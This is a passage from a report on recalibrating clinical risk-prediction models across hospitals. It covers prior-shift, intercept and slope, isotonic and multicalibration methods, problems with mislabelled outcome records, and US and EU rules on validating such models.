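The cheapest repair needs one number from the new hospital, the share of its patients who have the outcome. By Bayes' rule, a patient's odds of the outcome are the odds in the whole population, multiplied by a factor for how much more typical the patient's findings are of people with the outcome than of people without it. If that factor is the same at both hospitals, only the population odds have to change:

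new odds = predicted odds × [π₂ / (1 − π₂)] ÷ [π₁ / (1 − π₁)]

Here π₁ is the rate in the training data and π₂ the rate at the new hospital. This is the prior-shift formula used earlier for pneumonia and for the two hospitals with different rates of illness. It assumes that people with the outcome look the same at both hospitals, and so do people without it. Flores and colleagues consider this reasonable when the disease causes the findings, as pneumonia causes a shadow on an X-ray. The assumption is harder to defend for Pacmed Critical, because age and oxygen treatment come before a readmission instead of resulting from it.

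A hospital can partly check the assumption without knowing individual patients' outcomes. If the assumption holds, a lower rate of the outcome must also lower the model's average prediction, because fewer patients look like cases. The assumption failed this check for the OLVG model. The outcome was rarer at Amsterdam UMC than at OLVG, yet the model's average prediction rose from 6.8% to 10.0%. The formula would have reduced that average only to about 8.6%, still above the actual rate of 5.9%.

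The next repair is to shift the intercept. The hospital collects predictions and outcomes for its own patients, fits the calibration regression from the first section with the slope fixed at 1, and adds the resulting intercept to every prediction on the log-odds scale. This corrects the average prediction whatever caused the error, but it moves every prediction in the same direction. Shifting the OLVG model to match Amsterdam UMC's overall rate would give heart-surgery patients a predicted risk of about 5%, still more than twice the real figure. The other patients' predicted risk would drop from 11.3% to about 7%, below their real 9.2%, so they would look safer to discharge than they are.

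Estimating the slope as well corrects predictions that are too extreme or too moderate. Statisticians call this logistic recalibration, and machine-learning researchers call it Platt scaling. Estimating the slope takes more data. In a worked example in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, a precise enough measurement of the ratio of observed to expected cases takes 423 patients (182 with the outcome), while one of the slope takes 949 (408 with the outcome).

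A flexible curve can correct errors that a straight line on the log-odds scale misses. Isotonic regression, for example, sorts patients by predicted risk and fits a step function that can rise or stay level but never fall. With few patients, the steps reflect chance variation. *Calibrated Alzheimer's Conversion Risk in Mild Cognitive Impairment* (2026) fitted both isotonic regression and Platt scaling, the straight-line method, to data from 205 patients. The calibration slope after isotonic regression was 0.14, meaning the predictions had become far too extreme. After Platt scaling, the slope's confidence interval included the ideal value of 1.

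With still more data, a hospital can change the model itself. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, describe a way to do this for boosted trees without starting again. They keep every split that the model learned elsewhere and re-estimate only the value at the end of each branch:

refitted value = d × old value + (1 − d) × local value

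The weight d, between 0 and 1, comes from cross-validation on the local patients. If no local patient reaches the end of a branch, that branch keeps its old value. Unlike the simpler repairs, refitting can change how the model ranks patients. The last option is to train a new model on local data alone, as hospitals do with the second version of Epic's sepsis model.

### An algorithm and an example

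For the two middle repairs, a hospital could proceed as follows:

1. Collect the model's predictions and the recorded outcomes for consecutive recent patients, from a period when staff did not see the predictions.
2. Set aside the most recent patients for testing.
3. On the rest, fit the intercept alone, then the intercept and slope together.
4. Keep the second version only if it fits better by more than chance would explain.
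5. Replace each prediction p with 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b · logit(p))).
6. Check the new predictions on the patients set aside, overall and in each important group.

Suppose a model comes from a hospital where 18% of patients had the outcome. At the new hospital, it predicts a 10% risk for 800 patients, 64 of whom have the outcome, and a 50% risk for another 200, 60 of whom have it.

| | 800 lower-risk patients | 200 higher-risk patients | Average |
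|---|---|---|---|
| Original predictions | 10% | 50% | 18% |
| Prior-shift formula (odds × 0.64) | 6.7% | 39% | 13.2% |
| Intercept only (a = −0.52) | 6.2% | 37% | 12.4% |
| Intercept and slope (a = −0.85, b = 0.73) | 8% | 30% | 12.4% |
| Observed | 8% | 30% | 12.4% |

Adjusting the intercept alone corrects the average predicted risk but leaves predictions too low for lower-risk patients and too high for higher-risk patients. Adjusting the slope as well fits both groups exactly, but only because a line can pass through any two points.

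Step 2 matters for the same reason. As with the aortic-repair model, a logistic fit always has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 on the data it was fitted to, so those values are little evidence of how well it will work for future patients. *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis*, on lung inflammation after radiotherapy, reports those values after updating both the intercept and the slope. Updating the intercept alone cut it from 1.805 to −0.045 but left the slope wrong. *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026), on appendicitis in children, also recalibrated and tested on the same patients, and describes the improvement as only apparent.

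Recalibration can correct an error only if the model also makes that error on the patients used to fit the recalibration. The model in *A Vision Transformer for ECG-Based Detection of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2026) detects weak pumping of the heart. On 4,092 outside patients it predicted an average risk of 28.4%, against a real rate of 8.72%. The calibration slope was 1.06 and the intercept −2.01. The developers had caused the error by giving extra weight to the rare positive cases in training, so it also appeared in their own validation data, and they could use that data to correct it. After the correction, the average prediction for the outside patients fell to 8.6% and the intercept rose to 0.02. The AUROC stayed at 0.878, and the same patients were above the equivalent threshold.

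Recalibrating a model on its home hospital's data does not correct an error that arises when the model moves to other hospitals. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) evaluates a model that predicts death in intensive care. After this recalibration, the model had a calibration slope of 0.90 to 0.98 on three test sets from its home hospital, but 0.72 in eICU, a database of more than 200 US hospitals.

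### How the repairs performed

In *External validation of machine learning models for estimation of mortality*, Mosfeldt, Jørgensen and colleagues (2026) tested models that predict death after a hip fracture on 5,055 patients at two Stockholm hospitals. They had built the models on 1,186 earlier patients, of whom 32% died within a year, compared with 27% in Stockholm. The data on deaths came from the national civil register, so hospital coding did not affect the label.

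| One-year model | Average prediction | Calibration slope | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 38% | 1.09 | 0.77 |
| Random forest | 18% | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Regression | 35% | 0.14 | 0.74 |

All three models were trained on the same patients and ranked the Stockholm patients about equally well. Two overestimated the risk, one underestimated it, and the regression's predictions were far too extreme. A lower death rate can't produce errors in opposite directions, so part of the miscalibration must come from the models or from how the inputs carried over to the Stockholm data. The Stockholm records lacked one input, a mobility score, so the researchers constructed it from two other scales.

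They recalibrated the boosted trees with isotonic regression on repeated random resamples. The average one-year prediction fell from 38% to 24%, and the average three-month prediction fell from 22% to 12%, against an actual rate of 15%. The AUROCs did not change. The corrected predictions are much closer, but slightly too low. The researchers fitted and tested the correction on the same patients.

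Elayan, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of correcting a model on the same general-practice patients in *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)*, a study of five-year survival after diagnosis. They rebuilt an existing model on 55,593 English patients diagnosed from 2004 to 2012, then tested it on patients diagnosed up to the end of 2014. For each regional test, they left that region out of the earlier data.

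| Test patients | Number | AUROC | Predicted survival | Observed survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of England | 10,907 | 0.79 | 76% | 79% |
| North East | 235 | 0.79 | 75% | 75% |
| London | 1,492 | 0.80 | 75% | 81% |

Survival among patients in London was 5.8 percentage points higher than the model predicted, before rounding. Treatment may have improved, or London's doctors may have diagnosed the disease earlier, which lengthens survival from diagnosis even if nobody lives longer. The deaths came from linked national records, but the date of diagnosis still depended on local practice.

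The researchers then tried four corrections: adjusting the intercept, adjusting the intercept and slope, building a new model that gave more weight to earlier patients who resembled the target patients, and building a new model on the target patients alone. In England as a whole and in London, all four removed nearly all of the average error, and none changed the ranking of patients much. In the North East, which had 235 patients, the original model needed no correction, and the first two methods did no harm. The model built only on local patients performed badly there, with an AUROC of 0.73 and a calibration slope of 0.29 after correction for overfitting. The weighted model had a calibration slope of 0.77.

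The model can also be recalibrated without new data. Adjusting it to the most recent of its training patients, those from 2010 to 2012, cut the error on later patients from 3.0 percentage points to less than 1. A developer whose training data span many years can do this before releasing a model.

Recalibrating with a flexible curve does not guarantee a good slope either. *Reply to ‘Interpreting the clinical utility and generalizability’* reports results for a model of complications after surgery, recalibrated with a smooth curve. In outside hospitals, all the intercepts were between 0.003 and 0.023. The slope was 0.98 to 0.99 for death in hospital, but as low as 0.48 for kidney injury and respiratory failure. This may be partly because those two complications depend more than death does on which tests and treatments doctors order.

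### Calibrated but not useful

A well-calibrated model isn't necessarily useful. Flores and colleagues give the example of a forecast that assigns everyone the average risk. It is perfectly calibrated but can't help a doctor choose between patients.

*Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* found a real case among its six groups of patients, who had all had surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. A model trained in Graz, Austria, had the best calibration of the outside models at the Cleveland Clinic. The researchers judged its usefulness by net benefit, which counts the patients rightly treated and subtracts a penalty for those wrongly treated:

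net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

Here n is the number of patients and t is the risk above which a doctor would treat. At a threshold of 20%, four unnecessary treatments offset one necessary treatment. The Graz model's net benefit was almost the same as the net benefit of giving every patient chemotherapy. Its predictions in Cleveland ranged only from about 20% to 45%, so a doctor with a threshold below 20% would treat everyone, and one with a threshold above 45% would treat nobody.

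The model's calibration was also good only by comparison. By the published figures, about 46% of the Cleveland patients were no longer free of cancer after five years. That is at the top of the model's range of predictions, so its average prediction was probably somewhat low. Recalibration could raise that average but could not distinguish between patients who receive the same prediction.

The study also suggests that a hospital could improve calibration by choosing a different model. In the comparison of patients treated by surgery alone, the model from the hospital with the most similar recurrence rate had the lowest or second-lowest calibration error for every target hospital. A hospital needs only its own recurrence rate to make that choice.

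### Training on many hospitals

Pooling one hospital's data with another's gave a small gain in the Dutch study, and a wider range of hospitals might give more. Londschien and colleagues collected records of 400,000 patients from nine intensive-care databases in the United States, Europe and China, covering more than 200 hospitals. They found that the best use of outside data depends on how many local patients a hospital has. A hospital with very few should use a model trained on outside data unchanged, one with more should refit that model, and one with enough should train only on its own patients.

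The point at which outside data stop helping depends on how similar the patients are. For predicting creatinine, a model trained on fewer than 100 patients from a Chinese children's hospital matched one trained on six mostly adult databases. Earlier work on the same data, cited by the researchers, found that quadrupling the outside data improves a model about as much as doubling the local data. A hospital with 1,000 patients of its own could therefore gain about as much from adding 1,000 more as from increasing the outside data from 100,000 patients to 400,000.

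Pooling can also reward a model for being right in every database instead of only on average. Londschien and colleagues use anchor regression, which minimises:

sum of squared errors + (γ − 1) × sum over databases of [patients × (average error)²]

With γ = 1 the method is ordinary regression. A larger γ penalises errors in average calibration, where a model's predictions are too high in one database and too low in another. The method reduced squared error on new databases by about 1% in several cases and 3% for the children's hospital. In some cases, matching even a small gain with local data alone would have taken about twice as many patients. Choosing γ is difficult, because cross-validation on similar hospitals picks a value that is too small for a very different one.

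The penalty treats every difference between databases as one the inputs should explain. The outcomes here came from laboratory values and treatments. If they had come from billing codes, the method could have pushed the model to attribute differences in coding to differences between patients.

In October 2026, *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* compared two kinds of input across three databases. Patients' measurements over time improved the prediction of death across institutions. The pattern of what staff measured, and when, also helped, but less consistently, and its contribution was sensitive to changes in measurement routines. Adapting the model to the new setting recovered part of the lost performance. Training on several institutions may reduce the dependence on local routines, but according to the paper this needs further investigation.

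The evidence on transfer between intensive care units is also narrow. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* reviewed 572 studies and found that only 84 included external validation. Of those, 67 used MIMIC, a database from a single Boston hospital.

The small hospitals that most need to pool data may also gain the least from it. Brown, Malin and Davis (2026), in *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models*, studied a readmission score in a Tennessee network with one large urban hospital and two small ones in mostly rural areas. By a standard formula, recalibrating the score required about 14,200 records at the large hospital, which had 42,303. One small hospital needed 16,461 records and had 3,187, and the other needed 15,299 and had 905. These requirements are high partly because the score separates patients poorly, with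 AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.68, and estimating a calibration slope takes many patients when their predictions barely differ.

Recalibrating the model on the small hospitals' own data brought its calibration there closer to the ideal but made the results more variable. Pooling all three hospitals' records gave almost the same correction as using the large hospital's records alone, because the large hospital supplied 88% to 97% of the pooled records. A pooled correction therefore fits the largest hospital best.

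Brown and colleagues also tried enlarging the small datasets by copying records or by training a neural network to generate artificial patients. They conclude that artificial patients helped, but their simulation on eICU data gives only mixed support. At the smallest group of hospitals in the South, pooling real records came much closer to ideal calibration than any of the artificial data in the published comparison. Copying made almost no difference, as one would expect, since a copied record contains no new information.

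If the law prevents hospitals from sharing records, they can use federated training. Each hospital trains a copy of a shared model on its own patients and sends back only the updated weights. A central server averages these, usually giving larger hospitals more influence, and returns the result for another round. Brown and colleagues mention this as a privacy option but did not test it. A federated model learns from the same labels as a pooled one, so it picks up their errors, and the largest hospital can dominate it too.

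### Calibration in every group

The OLVG model's errors at Amsterdam UMC call for separate corrections for heart-surgery patients and everyone else. Multicalibration extends this idea to many groups at once, including overlapping ones such as heart-surgery patients, women and people over 80. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) defines it as calibration that holds even within each of a rich collection of groups. For every group g and every predicted value v:

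P(Y = 1 | prediction = v, patient in g) ≈ v

The basic algorithm searches for a group and a level of predicted risk where the average error exceeds a chosen tolerance. It shifts those predictions and searches again until no such error remains. Each shift lowers the model's overall squared error, so the process must end.

Multicalibration is useful when people with different priorities rely on the same score. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) gives the example of a hospital that uses a risk score to decide who gets a follow-up visit. A simple adjustment can turn a multicalibrated score into nearly optimal decisions for a broad range of trade-offs between missed cases and unnecessary visits, so clinics with different priorities could share the score.

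Ordinary training does not produce calibration in each group, because it minimises the average error and a small group contributes little to the average. *In-Training Multicalibrated Survival Analysis for Healthcare via Constrained Optimization* (2025) therefore makes this a constraint on training. Companies have been slow to adopt such methods. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) say in *MCGrad* that this is because the methods require users to list the groups by hand, do not work on very large datasets, or make other measures of performance worse.

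A more basic limit for a hospital is the number of outcomes in each group. Amsterdam UMC's records contain roughly 800 eligible patients a year, just under half of them heart-surgery patients. At an outcome rate of 2.2%, the heart-surgery group would have eight or nine outcomes a year, so collecting 100 would take more than a decade.

Modenesi and colleagues, whose audit of the care-management score appears earlier, find the groups from the data instead of listing them. Their method works as follows:

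1. Divide whole hospitals at random into three sets, one to build models if necessary, one to find groups and one to test them.
2. In the second set, train a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to predict the outcome.
3. Count two patients as similar if many of the trees sort them into the same final branch, and cluster similar patients into "pockets".
4. Assign the patients in the third set to these pockets, and measure the model's average error in each pocket and the difference in error between groups such as men and women.
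5. Report a pocket only if it has enough data, including at least 100 patients and, when hospitals are the units, patients from at least 15 hospitals.

The test uses different patients from those used to find the pockets, so it does not reuse the same outcomes. The confidence intervals account for the number of pockets. In simulations with a planted error, the method located differences between groups better than the strongest alternative in 15 of 17 scenarios. It did worse when the error followed a feature unrelated to the outcome, because such a feature does not affect how the pockets are formed.

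The researchers also audited APACHE IVa, a US score for the risk of death in hospital after admission to intensive care. In a low-risk subgroup containing half of the patients, the score predicted more than twice as many deaths as occurred. In a moderate-risk subgroup, they detected no error. Shifting the intercept to correct predictions for the first subgroup would therefore introduce error in the second. Two chest X-ray classifiers that had already been recalibrated had no detectable overall error, but they had errors within subgroups that cancelled out.

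### When the records are wrong

All of these repairs are meant to match the model's predictions to the recorded labels. In the earlier example, hospital A recorded 60% of cases and hospital B recorded 20%, and patients at both had a true risk of 10%. A model trained at A predicts a risk of 6%, while B's records show a rate of 2%. The table shows the prediction for B's patients after each repair.

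| Repair | Prediction at hospital B |
|---|---|
| None | 6% |
| Retrain on equal numbers of patients from A and B | 4% |
| Prior-shift formula with B's recorded rate | 2% |
| Intercept shift, with or without a slope | 2% |
| Isotonic regression, or retraining at B | 2% |
| Multicalibration with hospitals as groups | 2% |

Recalibration increases the model's error from 4 percentage points to 8. If doctors treat patients whose predicted risk is above 5%, they will stop treating some people who need it. The change would still pass every check against hospital B's records, and more data from B would only make the 2% estimate more precise.

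Independent chart reviews can show how many cases B's records miss, if the charts contain the evidence that the codes leave out. The reviewers have to read a random sample of the patients without a code, because that is where the missed cases are. If B has no false codes, the true rate is:

recorded rate + (1 − recorded rate) × share of uncoded charts with the disease

Suppose B has 10,000 patients, of whom 200 have a code. Among 300 randomly chosen charts without a code, reviewers should find about 24 missed cases, or 8%. The estimated true rate is then 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 13%. The intercept correction is +0.55 (roughly 0.2 to 0.9), whereas B's own records gave −1.14, so 300 charts are enough to reverse its direction. Entering 10% instead of 2% in the prior-shift formula raises the model's prediction from 6% to 10%. With only 100 charts, the interval would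 run from 5% to 15%, enough to show that B's records are incomplete but not that the model's predictions are too low.

The calculation works only if the sample contains enough cases, and a random sample finds few when the disease is rare. If 1% of patients had the disease and B recorded a fifth of them, 300 uncoded charts would contain two or three cases. A few dozen cases can correct the average, but correcting the slope took about 400 in the worked example above. If B misses the disease more often in some groups, such as younger patients, each group needs its own sample. Reviewers should not see the model's predictions, and at least two should read each chart, since reviewers often disagree, as those in Tasmania did.

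Chart review can find diagnoses that doctors made and nobody coded, but not diseases that nobody looked for. If a woman with a blood clot is sent home with antibiotics, her chart will describe a chest infection, and a reviewer would probably agree with it. Finding such cases requires testing a random sample of untested patients, or following patients to see who returns with the disease.

A review would have little to correct for Pacmed Critical, because hospitals seldom misrecord a return to intensive care. They do influence whether patients return, though, by choosing when to discharge them. If a hospital keeps heart-surgery patients in intensive care for an extra night, the recalibrated model will correctly predict that few of them will come back, but it will not show whether they could safely have left a day earlier.

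## What hospitals check and what the rules require

Recalibration starts with comparing a model's predictions with what happened to local patients. In the United States, that job falls mainly to hospitals, and the federal rule that gave them the most information about the models they buy expires at the end of December 2026.

### Two national surveys

In a *Health Affairs* paper, Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and her colleagues analysed answers from more than 2,400 US hospitals surveyed in 2023. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, 65% of the hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked their models' accuracy on their own organisation's data, and 44% had checked for bias.

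Hospitals that used models to predict inpatients' risk were more likely to report a local check than those that used them to choose outpatients for follow-up or to automate billing. The researchers suspect that staff wrongly think of administrative tools as low-risk. The care-management score trained on cost was used to choose outpatients. Local checks were also more common at hospitals that built their own models, had higher operating margins or belonged to a health system.

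The survey ran again from April to September 2024. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the federal health-IT office, reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive models. Of these, 82% had checked at least some of their models for accuracy and 74% for bias. For 2023, the brief reports that 44% of users had checked all or most of their models for bias and another 29% had checked some or a few. The 44% in the *Health Affairs* article therefore appears to count only the first group, so it is not comparable with the 74%. MedTech Dive quotes the article's researchers as concerned about the other 56%, but about half of those hospitals had checked at least a few models. From 2023 to 2024, the share of users that had checked all or most of their models rose from 44% to 57% for bias and from 63%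 to 71% for accuracy.

The table uses the stricter count for 2024. Critical access hospitals are very small and remote.

| Type of hospital | Uses predictive models | Checked all or most for accuracy | Checked all or most for bias | Monitors all or most after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Critical access | 50% | 59% | 47% | 47% |
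| Not critical access | 80% | 74% | 60% | 61% |
| Uses the leading record software | 90% | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Uses other record software | 50% | 52% | 45% | 49% |

Between the two surveys, the share of hospitals that check accuracy rose from 66% to 76% among those in systems but fell from 44% to 41% among independent hospitals.

These figures probably overstate how much checking hospitals do. Only 51% of hospitals responded in 2024, though the researchers weighted the answers to compensate. One person, typically the chief information officer, answered for each hospital, and 21% did not know whether anyone had checked for bias. Nearly identical shares of for-profit hospitals reported checking accuracy, checking for bias and monitoring (83%, 83% and 81%), which suggests that a few large chains gave one answer for all their sites.

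The survey counts a check on data from "your hospital or health system", so a small hospital can answer yes when nearly all the patients in the data came from a large sister hospital. Its examples of a check are sensitivity and specificity for accuracy, and equal false-positive rates for bias. Hospitals calculate these metrics against their own recorded labels, and none of the metrics measures calibration. A hospital that records one case in five could complete every check without noticing the under-recording.

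### The US certification rule

Hospitals need federally certified record software to take part in some Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, any developer that supplied a predictive tool as part of certified software has had to manage the tool's risks and give users 31 facts about it, known as source attributes or a "model card". According to Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these include who built and paid for the tool, its intended population, the data it learned from, how the developer validated it and how well it performs.

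The rule mainly required disclosure. A developer with no external validation could mark those entries unavailable, and nobody had to test the tool at the hospital that bought it.

At the end of 2025, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, proposed to drop the model cards. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) notes that the lost disclosures would include the nature of the training data and the external validation process. ONC had proposed to remove 34 of the programme's 60 criteria, but Vaidya's *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026) reports that the final rule removes 14. ONC kept the repeal of the model cards. Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026) reports that the repeal also ends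 federal audits of how developers monitor models for declining performance. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by the congressional watchdog, gives the effective date as December 28, 2026, so in early December the old requirements still apply for about three more weeks.

ONC's main reasons for the repeal were that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and anti-discrimination law. The expected saving of $1.55 billion covers the whole rule, so it does not show what the cards alone cost. A large majority of public comments opposed the repeal. Some argued that the cards' real readers were the hospital committees that choose and oversee software. This seems right, since a doctor treating a patient can do little with a description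 of a training set.

Nonalgorithmic suggests that hospitals write the 31 facts into their purchase contracts. A large system can probably do this, but an independent hospital has less bargaining power, and the survey suggests it is also the least likely to test the model itself. Nong and her colleagues had recommended that developers give hospitals more information, to prevent a "rich-get-richer" effect.

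### Anti-discrimination law and the FDA

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. Under a 2024 regulation, the ban covers "patient care decision support tools", from paper checklists to machine-learning models. Since May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. Nonalgorithmic treats the regulation as in force in November 2026, and as the only federal minimum standard left for the many tools that the FDA does not review. The regulation does not require external validation or local testing. The health department's explanation of it also leaves out patient scheduling, so overbooking based on predicted absences is probably not covered.

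The FDA reviews software that counts as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts some decision-support software if, among other conditions, a doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so chest X-ray classifiers are devices. The FDA's 2022 guidance also listed software that detects sepsis and alerts staff as an example of a device. By then, hospitals had been using Epic's first sepsis score, which had no FDA clearance, for at least five years. In January 2026 the agency revised that guidance and relaxed its approach to some tools, such as those that offer a doctor a single recommendation.

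The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices recommends that manufacturers test on data independent of the training data, describe where both datasets came from, and explain how they established the reference standard, the answer they treat as true for each patient. FDA guidance is not binding, even when final, but a manufacturer that ignores it can expect questions during review.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

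The European Union's AI Act comes closest to addressing labels directly. Article 10 requires providers of "high-risk" systems to document where their data came from, how they labelled them, and what they assume the data measure. Providers must also look for biases that could affect health or lead to discrimination. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors, and must take account of the geographical, behavioural and functional setting in which the system is meant to be used.

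That last requirement could mean that training data from three American health systems are not enough for a model used at a clinic in Portugal, but it does not require a test at every hospital. A separate article requires organisations that use a high-risk system to monitor it according to the provider's instructions.

None of this applies yet. The Act's high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment adopted in May 2026 postponed them. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives two new dates:

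- December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's third annex, which include emergency triage and public authorities' decisions on access to health services;
- August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

The second date may matter less than it seems, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where Article 10 would not apply directly.

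One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. A company that follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the Act, but by October 2026 only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covered quality management. Until there is a standard on data, nobody knows how much evidence about a label a provider will need. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment only postpones the problem.

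### What TRIPOD+AI asks of published studies

Most of the cases in this report came to light because researchers published validations. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 guideline, covers how to report such studies, and several of its 27 main items concern labels. Authors should define the outcome, explain how and when they assessed it, and say why they chose it. They should state whether they assessed it the same way across sociodemographic groups and, if the assessment required judgment, describe the assessors. They should also report the number and location of the centres, the treatments patients received, and how they handled any variation in performance between hospitals.

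The item on consistent assessment lists sociodemographic groups but not hospitals, so a study could comply with it without reporting that one hospital coded 60% of its cases and another coded 20%. Many journals endorse the guideline, but it has no legal force and does not apply to companies that sell a model without publishing a study.

### Would any of these have exposed the labels?

The table shows how each set of requirements would have applied to the two best-documented label problems if it had been in force when the developers released their models.

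| | Sepsis score trained on billing codes | Care-management score trained on cost |
|---|---|---|
| US certification rule | Partly. It required details of the training data and performance, but had no separate entry for the label. | Probably not. It covered only tools supplied with certified record software. |
| Section 1557 | No. It concerns discrimination, not accuracy. | Possibly. The score used age and sex, so a hospital would have had to consider its risks, but it did not use race. |
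| FDA review | Probably, because a reviewer would have asked about the reference standard. | Probably not, because the score chose patients for extra services and did not diagnose or treat. |
| Article 10 | Probably, in the provider's own documents. | Probably, if a public authority used the score to allocate services. |
| TRIPOD+AI | Yes, in a published study. | Yes, in a published study. |

A "yes" here means only that someone could have found out what the label was. To recognize the problem, a hospital that read "predicts total medical spending" would still have had to suspect that spending differs between equally ill patients. The usual check for racial bias, made against recorded costs, would have suggested that the model was unbiased.

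None of the five explicitly requires comparing the label with a second measure of illness, such as a chart review or a laboratory result. That comparison would have directly exposed the problem with the cost label, but only half of the sepsis problem. The other half was that the score relied on orders doctors had already placed.

### Central or local validation

Some people want a few well-equipped centres to test models for every hospital. Small hospitals don't have the staff to do this themselves and often, like the two in the Tennessee network, have too few patients. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) warns that when rural and independent hospitals with vulnerable patients fall behind in technology, those patients can get worse care. Separate testing also produces false alarms, because if 20 hospitals each tested a perfectly calibrated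 model, about one would find a statistically significant error by chance. A central tester could also apply the same definition of the outcome everywhere, which no hospital can do alone.

Local validation can catch a failure at one hospital that an average across hospitals hides, as it hid Groningen's in the Dutch study of newborns. A central test also goes out of date whenever a hospital's patients, scanners or protocols change. In Stanford HAI's *Healthcare Algorithms Don’t Always Need to Be Generalizable*, a researcher named Shah blames the economics of software, in which a company wants to "learn the model once and sell it 10 times". He thinks hospitals should insist on shareable recipes, such as playbooks and software notebooks, and use them to train and evaluate their own models.

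Shah's recipes would spare a small hospital much of the design work but would not give it more patients. A model trained locally would also learn the hospital's own coding habits. Evaluating a model is more realistic than training one, because a rough check needs far fewer records than a full recalibration. If 50 of a hospital's 500 patients had the outcome and the model separates patients only moderately well, the 95% confidence interval for the calibration intercept extends about 0.3 on either side of the estimate. That is too wide for fine adjustments but narrow enough to catch an error that doubles the odds. The sample is too small to be useful for estimating the slope.

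The two approaches can therefore be combined. A central laboratory could define the outcome, write the query and test the model at dozens of hospitals, and each hospital could run the same query on a few hundred of its own patients. But the laboratory could not supply the label sensitivity of a hospital it had never visited. Sensitivity varied too widely among the German hospitals that coded severe sepsis for an average to help another hospital much, so the staff there would still have to read a few hundred of their own charts.
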